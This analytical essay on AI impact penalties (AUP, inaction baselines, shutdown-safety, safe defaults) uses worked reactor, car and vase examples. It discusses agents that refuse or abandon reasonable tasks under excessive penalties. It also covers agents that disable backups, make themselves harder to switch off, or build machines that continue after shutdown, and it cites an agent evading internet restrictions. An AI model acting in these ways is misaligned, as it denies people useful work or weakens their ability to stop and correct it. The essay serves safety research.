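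Shutdown-safety could be an instance of this. Any agent is safer if people can interrupt it without harm, but that doesn't mean "impact" has to include everything that might happen after an interruption. Turner was talking about test cases, not his own list, so this is an inference about why he dropped it.

In the same post, TurnTrout also says that he went wrong by asking which things are impactful, when he should have asked why people think of things as impactful. *Reframing Impact* therefore starts with why some events seem like a big deal, then asks why capable AI systems would tend to cause catastrophes and how to build ones that don't. In this series, a good impact measure must be easy to specify and must rate catastrophic plans as high-impact and reasonable plans as low-impact.

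The 2018 list had no requirement like the last of these. A critic pointed out at the time that a fixed penalty of 1.01 for every action would satisfy everything on the list except the requirement that the concept make intuitive sense, even though an agent with that penalty would never do anything. Turner answered that he had concentrated on ruling out bad plans, and he agreed that AUP should be more permissive in some ways. The newer standard counts it against a penalty when the agent refuses a reasonable job, which the 2018 list did not.

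Turner also admitted, in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, that his first post on AUP had explained the idea confusingly, but he does not seem to have withdrawn either of his practical arguments for shutdown-safety. Both still apply whether or not we call the danger "impact".

### Aborting a plan and switching off the agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a related requirement that an AI's plans should be "abortable". He imagined an AI that has to paint a car pink and builds self-replicating nanomachines to do it. If someone presses a shutdown button, the AI stops, but the nanomachines may keep working and copying themselves. An AI with an abort button would have designed the nanomachines so that, at any moment, a single instruction makes them and all their copies destroy themselves. The unfinished plan and the abort together should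 leave the world almost as it was.

Let $V_k$ be the value of the world if the agent simply stops after $k$ steps, and $A_k$ its value if the agent instead aborts the task in an orderly way. A plan is shutdown-safe if every $V_k$ is close to $V_0$, and abortable if every $A_k$ is. Starting a reactor that has no safety systems may be abortable but not shutdown-safe: $V_1$ could be 0, because the reactor melts down if the agent abandons it, while $A_1$ is 9.5, because the agent can still shut it down properly.

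Unlike a power cut, an abort requires the agent to keep working for a while. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. Somebody has to steer during those ten seconds, and the agent can do so if the operator aborts the trip but not if the operator cuts the power.

An abort therefore doesn't help when the computer crashes or loses power. It is also least useful when the operator no longer trusts the agent, because an operator who suspects the agent of deceiving people has little reason to rely on it to carry out another plan, even a short one.

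A designer can get around this by having a separate device carry out the abort. For example, an automatic system could shut the reactor down whenever the agent's signal disappears. Switching off the agent would then trigger the abort, so $V_k$ would equal $A_k$ and an abortable plan would also be shutdown-safe. But an agent could use the same method to build machines that continue its work after it is switched off. Turner noted that an AUP agent's operations do not necessarily stop when the agent does, and he left open whether this is a problem in practice, though it clearly would be with self-replicating nanomachines.

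### Doing the same work in a safer order

Refusal is often unnecessary because the agent can do the same work in a different order. If it installs the safety systems before starting the reactor, the land's value might fall from 10 to 9.5 with an idle plant, then to 9 with a safe, running plant. The total penalty is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, compared with 19 for the opposite order under the symmetric measure. With a reward of 5 and a penalty weight of 1, the agent scores 4, so it builds the plant.

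The value of the land only falls in this order, so the total penalty is as small as possible. An agent that plans ahead will look for such an order, because any dip and recovery in the land's value adds to the penalty. A careful engineer would choose the same order for much the same reason.

This can even make up for a mistake in the reward. Suppose again that the designer forgets about safety and gives the 5 points as soon as the reactor produces electricity. With penalty weight $w$, starting the reactor without the safety systems and then stopping scores $5 - 10w$, while fitting them first scores $5 - w$. The agent therefore fits them first at any positive weight, even though they earn it no reward. It freezes, as in the earlier version of this example, only if it cannot fit the safety systems first or does not know they are needed.

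Software engineers already design some tasks so that they can be interrupted safely. A program moving records from one database to another could delete the old copy and then write the new one, but stopping in between would lose the records. If the program instead writes and checks the new copy before deleting the old one, the worst result of an interruption is a spare copy. Many databases also let programmers group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops halfway through, the database discards the unfinished changes.

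Turner made a strong claim along these lines in 2018. He said that nobody had yet pointed out a goal that AUP could not pursue in a low-impact way, and that AUP ruled out only particular methods of reaching some goals. This fits the power plant and the database, but it is less convincing for tasks that are dangerous to leave unfinished whichever available method the agent uses.

### Tasks with no safe order

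Driving is one of these tasks. The agent can install a safety system in advance, but it cannot steer in advance, because each correction responds to where the car is at that moment. At motorway speed, no order of steering movements makes it safe to let go of the wheel.

Lindner and colleagues contrast a cleaning robot, which can usually stop at any time without harm, with a driving agent, which cannot. For tasks that require continuous control, they suggest that experts might design a safe baseline policy, but warn that this takes time and is not always possible. They regard designing safe baselines for such tasks as an open problem that researchers must solve before applying impact penalties to them.

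Turner raised this difficulty too, in the same list that contains the shutdown-safe requirement. He asked how an agent could ever build a self-driving car to take someone called Bob to work if it incurred a separate penalty for each of the car's movements, which he thought seemed too restrictive. He was discussing offsetting, but the point applies equally to shutdown-safety.

The table sorts some tasks by what happens if the agent stops in the middle.

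| Task | If someone switches the agent off | If the agent aborts | Which requirement allows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a plant, safety systems first | The plant stands idle | The agent leaves or dismantles it | Both |
| Moving records, copying before deleting | A spare copy remains | The agent deletes the spare copy | Both |
| Driving at motorway speed | The car probably crashes | The agent pulls over | Abortable only |
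| Performing surgery | The patient has an open wound | The agent closes the wound | Abortable only, if closing is safe |
| Jumping over a gap | The robot falls | The robot cannot turn back | Neither |

If an agent refused these tasks, the main loss would be driving, surgery and similar work. These are valuable jobs that people do every day, and they can reasonably be stopped early, but only if whoever is doing them stays in control a little longer. The jump, which Lindner and colleagues use to criticise inaction rollouts, is a harder case because even a willing and capable agent cannot undo it in mid-air.

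Supporters of refusal can reply that the agent should choose a method that is safer to interrupt. A shuttle that moves at walking pace and rolls to a halt when its controller fails can still take someone to work. This works for some journeys, but it gives up most of the value of having a car. It also doesn't help with surgery, which is no safer to abandon partway when done slowly.

A better reply is that a dangerous job should have a backup. In an aircraft with two pilots, one can take over if the other loses consciousness. If an agent and its backup each fail on 1% of trips, and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10,000. Refusing until someone provides a backup is a much milder policy than refusing altogether. But the backup must be able to drive well enough to stop the car, and it must not fail for the same reason as the agent, as two copies of the same software on the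 same network could.

### Side effects discovered late

An agent can only plan a safe order of work if it knows in advance which states are dangerous. Filan's objection to the stepwise baseline was partly about agents that find out later. Suppose an agent running a factory releases a solvent it believes is harmless, then learns a week later that the solvent is seeping into a town's water supply. The agent could not have prevented this by planning a better order, because it did not know the solvent was harmful.

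By then, doing nothing lets the water become contaminated. As with the running reactor, a symmetric penalty discourages the rescue, while a decrease-only penalty allows it.

Two details of Turner's 2018 proposal make the problem worse. First, the agent subtracts the penalties it has already incurred from the value of any plan that involves acting. Turner added this so that an agent would not repeat a penalized action indefinitely without counting the penalties from earlier attempts. Second, a plan to do nothing from now on is exempt from this subtraction. Suppose the agent has used 0.9 of a penalty budget of 1 when it learns about the solvent, and cleaning up would use another 0.2. The task utility is at most 1, so cleaning up can score no more than $1 - 0.9 - 0.2 = -0.1$. Doing nothing scores at least 0, so the agent leaves the solvent in the water.

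Turner also proposed a check, which he called intent verification, to stop agents from taking odd actions just to reduce the penalty. It gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that does not advance the agent's own goal more than doing nothing would. Cleaning the water does not help the factory produce anything, so this check rules it out. It would also stop an agent rewarded only for electricity from fitting the safety systems first. Turner thought the check might be too strict but preferred that to one that was too lax.

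Turner meant intent verification partly to prevent offsetting, in which an agent undoes an effect of its earlier actions. An agent that cleans up its own solvent is also offsetting, so the designer needs to allow this cleanup while still forbidding the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues argue that offsetting is desirable when it reverses something the agent did on the way to its goal, such as opening a door, but undesirable when it reverses a consequence of reaching the goal, such as the vase being intact. If the designer has a causal graph (a diagram of what causes what), the penalty could discourage the agent from interfering with anything that the goal state causes and let it offset everything else.

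This rule works well for the solvent, which is a by-product of the work, but badly for a power plant whose goal state is a running reactor. If the reactor leaks radiation, the leak is a consequence of reaching the goal, so under the rule the agent would leave it alone. A more careful description of the goal would fix this, but an impact penalty is meant to protect people when the designer has described the goal carelessly. Lindner and colleagues also say it is unclear how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

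The age of a side effect also matters. Naiff and Goel think that some short-term offsetting is desirable, but they warn against reversing changes made long ago, because other people may since have made decisions based on them. An agent that diverted a stream last week can probably divert it back, but if it did so ten years ago, there may now be houses on the old stream bed. So an agent should have more freedom to correct recent effects than old ones. It can still tell people about the old effects it finds, provided that the penalty does not discourage this too.

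### Refusing to start and refusing to finish

The arguments for refusal apply before the agent begins. If it never starts the reactor, the land stays as it was and the operator can switch the agent off at any time. Once the reactor is running, the same arguments favor continuing, because interruption is dangerous. The agent should then get through the dangerous period as quickly as possible.

Naiff and Goel's argument for overestimating impact also fails here, because it assumes that an overly cautious agent is merely less useful. If doing nothing leads to a meltdown, an agent that overestimates the impact of adding the safety systems may allow the disaster that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

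Turner's record of past penalties partly protects against freezing. Because the agent carries these penalties forward, it scores a plan the same at the midpoint as at the start, unless it has learned something new. An agent rewarded only for a safe plant will therefore finish a plan it knowingly accepted. The protection fails when the agent is surprised or when someone else started the job.

Shutdown-safety does not actually require the designer to penalize the recovery. It would be enough to penalize a plan for its worst stopping point:

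$$W = \max_{k}\; \max(0,\, V_0 - V_k)$$

If the agent starts the reactor first, $W$ is 10, because the worst time to stop is just after the reactor has started. The penalty still exceeds the reward of 5, so the agent refuses. But suppose the agent reaches the midpoint anyway because it learned of a fault too late. Its history now includes the worst stopping point, so $W$ is 10 whether or not it finishes. Finishing earns 5 points and adds nothing to the penalty, so the agent finishes. If the agent has instead taken over a half-built plant from someone else, $V_0$ is already 0 and $W$ is 0, so it can add the safety systems without penalty.

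This formula is only an untested illustration, and it has its own faults. Once the agent has passed through a point with a value of 0, it can burn down the neighbouring farm without increasing $W$. The designer could add the end-to-end change to the penalty to cover the farm, but this would bring back the incentive to return the vase to the belt. The formula also ignores gains, so it would not penalize an agent for becoming more powerful. Still, unlike the symmetric stepwise penalty, it lets a designer discourage an agent from starting a dangerous job without discouraging it from finishing one.

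An agent could also ask a person before it refuses. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with the reward for the task. This works well before a task starts, since a reactor can stay off until someone answers. It is much less help partway through a task. An agent that discovers a problem at motorway speed has no time to ask, so the designer must decide beforehand what it should do.

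### How often people stop agents partway

If interruptions are rare, refusing every task with a dangerous middle is expensive. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the agent stops for good just after starting the reactor. With the same land values, a finished plant reduces the value of the land by 1 and a meltdown reduces it by 10, so the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 10 = 1 + 9p$$

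The agent receives its 5 points only if it finishes, so the expected reward is $5(1-p)$. This exceeds the expected loss as long as $p$ is below $2/7$, or about 29%. When $p$ is 1%, the difference is 3.86 points.

The decrease-only stepwise penalty of 10 equals the expected loss if interruption were certain. The symmetric penalty of 19 is more than the expected loss at any probability of interruption. Both are therefore far too high as estimates of the likely damage, although a designer might still want one of them as a safety margin.

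If the loss from a meltdown is $L$ instead of 10, the agent should go ahead only when $p$ is below $4/(4+L)$, which is about 0.4% for a loss of 1,000. Refusal therefore makes much more sense when an interruption could be catastrophic than when it would cause an ordinary accident.

Putting $p$ directly into the penalty would let the agent lower its penalty by making itself harder to switch off. Interruptions are also more likely at some moments than at others, so an average over a whole job could understate the risk at the midpoint. For example, an operator who sees a reactor running without safety systems is more likely to switch the agent off than one who sees an empty field. Turner suggested that overseers could commit in advance not to switch the agent off before a set period ends, unless they see bad behaviour or the agent reports that its safeguard has come into effect. That would make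 interruptions rarer, but the remaining ones would come when something had already gone wrong.

Interruptions do not always depend on what the individual agent is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A pause that broad can stop a well-behaved agent partway through a task because of something another agent did, though one incident doesn't show how often this happens.

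For software agents, the damage from stopping partway depends largely on whether someone can restore an earlier state. If an agent saves a checkpoint before each risky change, an operator can stop it and go back to the last one. This works for files and databases under the operator's control, but not for an email the agent has already sent or a payment another company has received. An agent that prepares everything first and leaves the irreversible steps until the end can stop safely for most of the job, and needs a safe way to stop only during those last few steps.

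## Replacing "do nothing" with a safe default

A second response keeps the penalty but changes what the agent's actions are compared with. On this view, it is reasonable to penalize an agent for making the world different from how it would otherwise have been, but wrong to assume that the alternative to acting is always doing nothing. Doing nothing partway through a task can be dangerous, as when a driver lets go of the wheel.

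Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the baseline for the car on the winding road should be following the road. Lindner and colleagues argue more generally that the baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the agent harms neither its environment nor itself.

Starting the comparison earlier does not always help. The initial inaction baseline works for an agent that builds a plant from scratch, since there would be no reactor without the agent. But Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a human. If that agent had done nothing from the moment it took over, the car would have crashed.

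This creates the same incentive that made the agent put the vase back on the belt. With a symmetric measure, the agent is penalized for as long as the car is intact, because the car in the baseline is a wreck. After finishing the trip and collecting its reward, the agent could lower the penalty by wrecking the car. With a decrease-only measure, it has no reason to do this, but it can damage the car without penalty.

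The problem depends partly on when the baseline begins. If it began just before the handover, the human would have kept driving, and the comparison would be with an ordinary journey. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world where the AI was never switched on, would work this way. But it would not help if the human handed over because they felt faint, or if the car never had a human driver.

### The power plant with a safe default

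Let $\pi$ be the default policy, and let $V^\pi_k$ be the value of the land if the agent follows its plan for $k$ steps and the default then takes over. The total penalty is

$$P_\pi = \sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(V^\pi_{k-1} - V^\pi_k\big)$$

If the default is to do nothing, this is the same sum of jumps as before. Now suppose the default is to make safe whatever is running. Before the agent begins, nothing is running, so the land keeps its value of 10. Once the reactor is running, the default is to add the safety systems, which gives a value of 9. Once the plant is finished, there is nothing left to make safe, and the value is still 9.

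The values are therefore 10, 9 and 9 instead of 10, 0 and 9, and the symmetric penalty falls from 19 to 1. With a reward of 5 and a penalty weight of 1, building the plant scores 4, so the agent builds it.

The agent now also incurs a penalty for standing by. Suppose again that the designer gives the 5 points as soon as the reactor produces electricity, and that the penalty weight is 0.4. With the no-op as the default, adding the safety systems brought a penalty of 3.6, so the agent left them out. With the safe default, adding them brings no penalty. If the agent instead stays idle until the reactor melts down, the value drops from 9 to 0 and the agent incurs the 3.6 penalty. The agent scores 4.6 if it finishes the plant and 1 if it abandons it.

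The penalty now also counts harm that made no difference when the default led to a meltdown. If the agent burns down the neighbouring farm after starting the reactor, the values are 10, 9, 6 and 6, and the penalty rises from 1 to 4. The same applies to coffee spilled in the car. Suppose a clean car is worth 10, a stained one 9 and a wrecked one 0. If the default leads to a crash, the car is worth 0 with or without the spill, but if the default is to follow the road, the spill reduces its value from 10 to 9.

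The table gives the penalties for these cases, using the symmetric measure and a weight of 1.

| What the agent does | Default: do nothing | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the reactor, then adds the safety systems | 19 | 1 |
| Starts the reactor, burns the farm, adds the safety systems | 16 | 4 |
| Adds safety systems to a reactor that someone else left running | 9 | 0 |
| Lets that reactor melt down | 0 | 9 |
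| Spills coffee in a moving car | 0 | 1 |

A safe default could also help with offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot that opened the front door had no reason to close it. If the default is for the robot to close any door it has opened, it gets a penalty for leaving the door open and letting the wind break the vase.

The designer could then keep the stepwise baseline, which avoids a weakness of the initial baseline. Krakovna pointed out on AXRP (2021) that as an agent keeps acting, the world grows less like the one where it did nothing all along, so comparing the two becomes less relevant. But the default still has to treat the door differently from the vase on the belt. A robot whose default was to put back everything it had moved would incur a penalty for leaving the rescued vase in safety.

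### Where a safe default could come from

The most direct source of a safe default is an expert who writes down what the machine should do when it has to stop. A well-developed example from automated driving is the "minimal risk condition". SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. In some automated cars a human is responsible for reaching that state, while more highly automated cars must reach it themselves.

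This would be a natural default for an impact penalty, though researchers don't seem to have used it as one. It also shows that a good default takes a lot of work to design. Stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than driving on to the next exit, and pulling over is wrong if someone is trapped under the car.

A safe default can also come from what people usually do. In a comment on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020), Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen and using it as the stepwise baseline, which AUP would then improve on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, in which an agent can hand each decision to a human. The baseline is the agent's expected performance if it always did so. Kosoy's baseline is for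 judging performance rather than impact, but an impact penalty could use the same human's choices as its default.

Human behaviour is probably least informative in the situations where a safe default is most needed. Competent engineers do not start reactors without safety systems, so there would be few examples of what to do once a reactor is running without them. A default learned from people would also include their bad habits. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, an agent that does the same incurs no penalty.

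A third source is control engineering. Some methods let a machine learn or experiment only while it can still stay safe. The designer first specifies a set $F$ of failures, such as collisions. The safe region is then

$$\Omega = \{x : \text{some controller starting from } x \text{ can avoid } F \text{ for ever}\}$$

The machine can take any action while it is well inside $\Omega$, but a backup controller takes over before it leaves. Krakovna and colleagues list two papers among the methods that require a safe region to stay reachable. Gillula and Tomlin (2012) worked on a four-rotor drone that tracks a target on the ground, and Fisac and colleagues (2017) proposed a general framework for robots that learn to control themselves.

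The car in the earlier braking example needs 150 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If a stationary lorry is 200 metres ahead, the agent is free to choose its actions for another 50 metres, or about 1.7 seconds, before it must brake. The default is to brake in time, and it follows from the physics of the car, whatever the purpose of the trip.

The same definition covers jumping over a gap, which is neither shutdown-safe nor abortable. A robot in mid-air is inside the safe region as long as it can still land properly. If the default is to land, the agent is not penalized for a fall it is about to prevent.

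But someone still has to decide what counts as a failure, and the calculation depends on an accurate model of the machine. Krakovna and colleagues say that safe regions tend to be specific to a task and need a lot of human input. Their other objection, that reachability methods ignore the size of the damage, matters less here, because the safe region would supply only the default and the deviation measure would still account for the damage.

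### Does a safe default require knowing the task?

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had come to think that the baseline should represent what happens by default "rather than a safe course of action". They argue that a bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. The baseline is meant to filter out such events, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them.

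A commenter on the 2020 post asked whether an impact measure should also evaluate whether the baseline is good or bad. Krakovna replied that defining what should happen usually takes human input specific to the environment, which impact measures are generally meant to avoid. This objection is serious because a general penalty was supposed to save designers from listing everything an agent must not do, and writing a safe default for every job would bring back much of that work.

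Her red-light example shows how quickly a default can become complicated. The agent accelerates a car along a straight road, and the car then keeps a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. As with the open door, a stepwise no-op baseline penalizes the agent once, when it accelerates, and then gives it no reason to stop.

Replacing the no-op with "follow the road" would not fix this, because the pedestrian is on the road. The default would also have to make the car stop at red lights, give way to people who cross elsewhere and move aside for ambulances, so the designer would have to write a large part of a driving policy to specify it.

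I still think Krakovna and colleagues' argument proves less than it seems to. It is hard to deny that an agent causes a meltdown if it started the reactor and walked away. Their initial inaction baseline gets this case right, but not the handover, where the agent didn't set the car in motion but did replace a driver who would have steered.

A default can also depend on the machine without depending on the task. "Stop somewhere safe" works equally well for a taxi ride, a delivery or a trip to school, and it is easier to specify than any of them. Specifying one default for each kind of machine takes much less work than specifying one for each task, but more than using a universal no-op. Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that there may be no elegant answer and that designers may have to pick a baseline that is "not too bad in practice".

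### Defaults that do too much

A default that does more can also let the agent do more harm without penalty, because the agent isn't penalized for anything the default would have done anyway. Suppose the default is to finish the plant by the quickest route, which involves burning down the farm. Once the reactor is running, the land is worth 6 under this default, so the agent incurs a penalty of 4 for starting the reactor and no further penalty for burning the farm. With a symmetric measure, sparing the farm would add a penalty of 3, because the land would end up worth 9 instead of 6. In the extreme case, where the default is the agent's own plan, every $V^\pi_k$ is the same and there is no penalty.

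A better default therefore does just enough to avoid a disaster. For the plant, this could mean shutting the reactor down instead of finishing the job. If an idle plant leaves the land worth 9.5, and the default leaves a finished, safe plant alone, the values are 10, 9.5 and 9. The total penalty is still 1, so the agent still builds the plant, but half of that penalty now applies to the second step, which previously had no penalty.

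Even "make safe whatever is running" is too broad if taken literally, because it also covers a neighbour's reactor. An agent with no task would incur a penalty for leaving that reactor alone, so it might break in and install safety systems nobody asked for. Krakovna and colleagues' formal test for interference would not detect this, because the default itself is to interfere. The designer should therefore limit the default to things the agent has started or taken charge of.

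### The default needs a backup

The lower penalty assumes that something carries out the default. If the agent itself has to do this and someone cuts its power just after it starts the reactor, the reactor melts down and the land is worth 0 instead of 9.

The guarantee behind shutdown-safety changes accordingly. It is still true that

$$|V^\pi_0 - V^\pi_k| \le P_\pi$$

for every step $k$, but this now limits only the harm from switching to the default. The orderly abort in the previous section is one such default. An agent with a penalty budget of 1 could start the reactor first and add the safety systems afterwards, passing through a point where a power cut would cost 10. A safe default therefore makes the agent more useful by giving up protection against sudden disablement, unless a separate backup can take over.

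The penalty can take account of how reliable the backup is. Suppose it works with probability $q$ when the agent stops, and the reactor melts down if it fails. After the agent starts the reactor, the average value of the land if the agent stops is $9q$. The symmetric penalty for the whole plan is then

$$(10 - 9q) + (9 - 9q) = 19 - 18q$$

With no backup this is 19, and with a perfect one it is 1. An agent with a reward of 5 and a penalty weight of 1 builds the plant if $q$ is above $7/9$, or about 78%. That is alarmingly low for a reactor, because the example counts a meltdown as only 10. If a meltdown counts as 1,000, the backup has to work more than 99.8% of the time.

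To pull itself over after a fault, a car needs steering, brakes and sensors that still work. The backup must also detect that the agent has stopped and act before the danger becomes unavoidable. For the car behind the lorry, the backup has at most 1.7 seconds to do both.

The simulation should also use the backup in its current condition, not an ideal one. Suppose the agent breaks a perfectly reliable backup after starting the reactor. The simulated value drops from 9 to 0, so the penalty is 9. If the agent breaks the backup before starting the reactor, there is no penalty at first, because the land is worth 10 with or without a working backup, but starting the reactor then brings a penalty of 10. If the simulation assumed that the backup would work, the agent could break it without penalty in both cases.

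### What recent research uses

In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna listed as open questions how to define inaction outside toy environments and whether the stepwise baseline can work when the default outcome is bad. Both questions still seem open. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* observes that work on side effects often uses a baseline in which the agent takes no action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses a designated "baseline action", which need not be inaction.

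*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when doing nothing is a bad default. Its gridworlds are based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a child trapped inside. The agent can move, smash nearby vats or do nothing. It earns a task reward for reaching a goal but none for saving anyone.

In the simplest gridworld with a trapped person, the vat holding them stood on the agent's shortest route. An agent with only the task reward rescued the person about 99% of the time by smashing the vat to get past. When Tong and colleagues added a penalty for side effects, the rescue rate dropped to 0.3%. The penalty counted smashing the vat as a loss compared with doing nothing, but did not count leaving the person inside, so the agent took another route.

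Tong and colleagues kept the no-op baseline and added a second reward term that estimates how the agent's action would change what the trapped person could achieve, again compared with doing nothing. With both terms, the agent rescued the person at least 99.5% of the time in all four gridworlds where someone was trapped. In the two where no one was trapped, it took a longer route to avoid smashing vats.

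Instead of changing the default, this approach rewards the agent directly for helping. It worked well here, but the gridworlds are small and the trapped person is no worse off if the agent stops partway. A reward for helping would also not stop an agent from damaging a car that is about to crash in both simulated futures.

No one appears to have published a test of a safe default on a task with a dangerous midpoint, but such a test would not be hard to build. The agent could start a machine that destroys part of a gridworld unless something stops it within a few steps. Researchers could compare a no-op default with one that switches the machine off, disabling the agent at random moments, with and without a working backup, and measuring the damage.

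## Judging a step by what the agent will do next

The third response drops the assumption that the agent will stop after its next action. A surgeon who makes an incision normally goes on to close it, so a penalty that ignores the closing treats the patient as being left with an open wound, which probably won't happen. On this view, the penalty for a step should depend on the outcome of the agent's whole course of action.

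Lindner and colleagues argue for this with their example of the jump. Their simulated robot does nothing to prepare for landing, so the penalty for taking off includes the simulated crash, although a robot that had learned to jump would land on its feet. They therefore call for other ways of continuing the simulation after the action, such as having the agent follow its current policy. They would keep inaction for the baseline branch. They did not test this idea or give a formula for it, but we can work out what effect it would have in the power plant example.

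### Rolling out the agent's own policy

Suppose again that the land is worth 10 with no plant, 9 with a safe plant and 0 after a meltdown, and that the agent earns 5 for a safe plant and has a penalty weight of 1. As before, $V_k$ is the value of the land if the agent stops for good after $k$ of its $n$ steps. If the simulation lets the agent carry on after each action, every action leads to the final value $V_n$. In the baseline branch the agent still stops just before the action, which gives $V_{k-1}$. The total penalty is then

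$$P_{\text{own}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} f(V_{k-1} - V_n)$$

The penalty for starting the reactor is now 1, the difference between the empty land and the finished plant, down from 10 with inaction rollouts. But when the agent adds the safety systems, the baseline is still a meltdown, and the symmetric measure counts the difference between 0 and 9. The total is $1 + 9 = 10$, so the agent refuses the task. The decrease-only measure adds no penalty for averting the meltdown because that is a gain. Its total is 1, and the agent builds the plant.

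Even the figure of 10 depends on an agent with the symmetric measure finishing the job. At the midpoint, finishing brings a reward of 5 and a penalty of 9, so an agent that decides again at each step would stop there. An accurate simulation of its policy would therefore end in a meltdown, and starting the reactor would by itself incur a penalty of 10.

The policy and the penalty depend on each other, which could also hinder learning. A robot that has not yet learned to land will crash in the simulation whenever it jumps. The penalty then discourages it from jumping, so it never practises landing. A designer could avoid this by training the robot to land first, without an impact penalty.

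More seriously, the formula counts the same damage several times. Suppose an agent clears some land in three steps, which lower its value from 10 to 9, 8 and then 7. Inaction rollouts give a total penalty of 3. With own-policy rollouts, the first step has a penalty of 3 because all the damage is still to come, the second has a penalty of 2 and the third a penalty of 1, for a total of 6. If the agent did the same damage in 100 equal steps, the total penalty would be about 50 times the damage. The agent would even incur a penalty for standing idle if it planned to do damage later.

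The designer can avoid this by calculating the penalty only once, at the start of the task, by comparing a simulation of the agent's policy with a simulation of doing nothing. Krakovna, who posts on LessWrong as Vika, suggested something like this in July 2020. For the plant, this gives a penalty of 1. However, an own-policy rollout needs a better model of the world than an inaction rollout, because it requires predictions about everything the agent might do, not only about what happens when the agent does nothing. The agent must also stick to the policy that the designer simulated.

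A possible way to make the comparison fairer is to use the agent's policy in both branches. In one branch the agent acts now and then follows its policy, and in the other it waits one step first. If the reactor can survive one idle step, the agent builds a safe plant in both branches, so the penalty for every action is 0.

Unfortunately, the penalty would also be 0 if the agent planned to burn down the neighbouring farm, since the farm burns in both branches, one step later in the second. This version penalizes only actions where a one-step delay makes a difference. With a symmetric measure, an agent would incur a penalty for catching a falling vase but not for slowly demolishing a house.

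The one-step AUP formula also lets the agent act again in both branches, but it still restrains the agent because it measures what the agent could achieve, not what it plans to do. If an auxiliary goal is to keep a vase intact, the agent could still achieve that goal after waiting for a step, but not after breaking the vase. Predicting what the agent would actually do would hide this difference, because an agent that plans to break the vase would break it a step later anyway.

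A comment under *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* describes another way to take the rest of the plan into account, this time for whitelisting, in which the designer lists the kinds of change an agent may make and penalizes the others. At each step, the method runs two simulations, one with the latest action and one without it. It penalizes an effect only if the effect appears in the first simulation but not the second, and also happens under the full plan.

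This method would rightly not penalize the meltdown, which happens when the simulated agent starts the reactor and stops, but not under the full plan. If the agent burns the farm, the method would count the fire, which does happen under the full plan, as long as the simulated fire comes before the simulated meltdown. A critic in the same discussion thought that a reliable whitelist would need accurate causal information about each task, which is a demanding requirement. The critic also worried that an agent might do its damage through chains of small, permitted changes that nobody could model.

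### Scoring a block of steps at a time

Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a policy for a whole block of steps. The designer then compares the result with doing nothing from the start of the block. A one-step block gives the stepwise inaction baseline, and a block that covers the whole task gives the initial inaction baseline. They think a block length in between may be better than either.

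If both steps of building the plant fall within one block, the penalty is the same as in the end-to-end comparison, so the agent builds the plant under either measure.

The result is much worse if one block ends just after the agent starts the reactor. With an inaction rollout at the end of each block, the first block has a penalty of 10. The next block begins with a running reactor, so its baseline is a meltdown and the symmetric penalty for adding the safety systems is 9. The total penalty is again 19.

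If the reactor is dangerous for $g$ steps and the blocks are $\tau$ steps long, a randomly placed boundary falls in the dangerous period with probability $g/\tau$, which is 25% for $g = 3$ and $\tau = 12$. An agent that plans ahead can avoid the problem by waiting for a new block before it starts the reactor. But it can't avoid it this way if the dangerous period is longer than a block, or if it discovers the danger when a block is nearly over.

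The baseline must also stay fixed until the block ends. If the agent could start a new block at the midpoint, it would abandon the plant. This is the inconsistency over time that Turner objected to in whole-plan comparisons.

Naiff and Goel point out two drawbacks of using blocks. One is that the agent has a reason to offset its own effects within a block. They can accept this because they consider some short-term offsetting useful, but harmful offsetting can also be quick. For example, an agent could put the rescued vase back on the belt within seconds. Short blocks prevent this only if a new block happens to start between the rescue and the return.

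The penalty can also miss damage that appears after the block ends. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building in the last step of a block, neither that block nor the next one counts the breakage, just as the stepwise baseline misses it without a rollout. An inaction rollout at the end of the block would catch it, but would also assume that the agent stops there, so a robot in mid-jump would crash in the simulation.

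### The open door and the vase on the belt

The initial inaction baseline avoids having to decide where to put the boundaries. Its advantage over the stepwise baseline is clearest in an example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which a robot on its way to the shop must close the front door to stop the wind from breaking a vase.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the shop is worth 5, breaking the vase has a penalty of 3, and the time it takes to close the door subtracts 0.1. With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the robot incurs the penalty of 3 when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove it. With a symmetric measure, saving the vase adds another penalty of 3, because by then a broken vase is the default outcome. If the initial inaction baseline compares only the final states, the robot is penalized for the vase only if it breaks.

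| What the robot does | Stepwise, symmetric | Stepwise, decrease-only | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Closes the door | −1.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Only the robot with the initial baseline closes the door. The decrease-only measure was enough in the reactor example because the agent earned a reward for making the reactor safe. Here, the measure doesn't penalize closing the door, but the robot has no reason to spend even a moment doing it.

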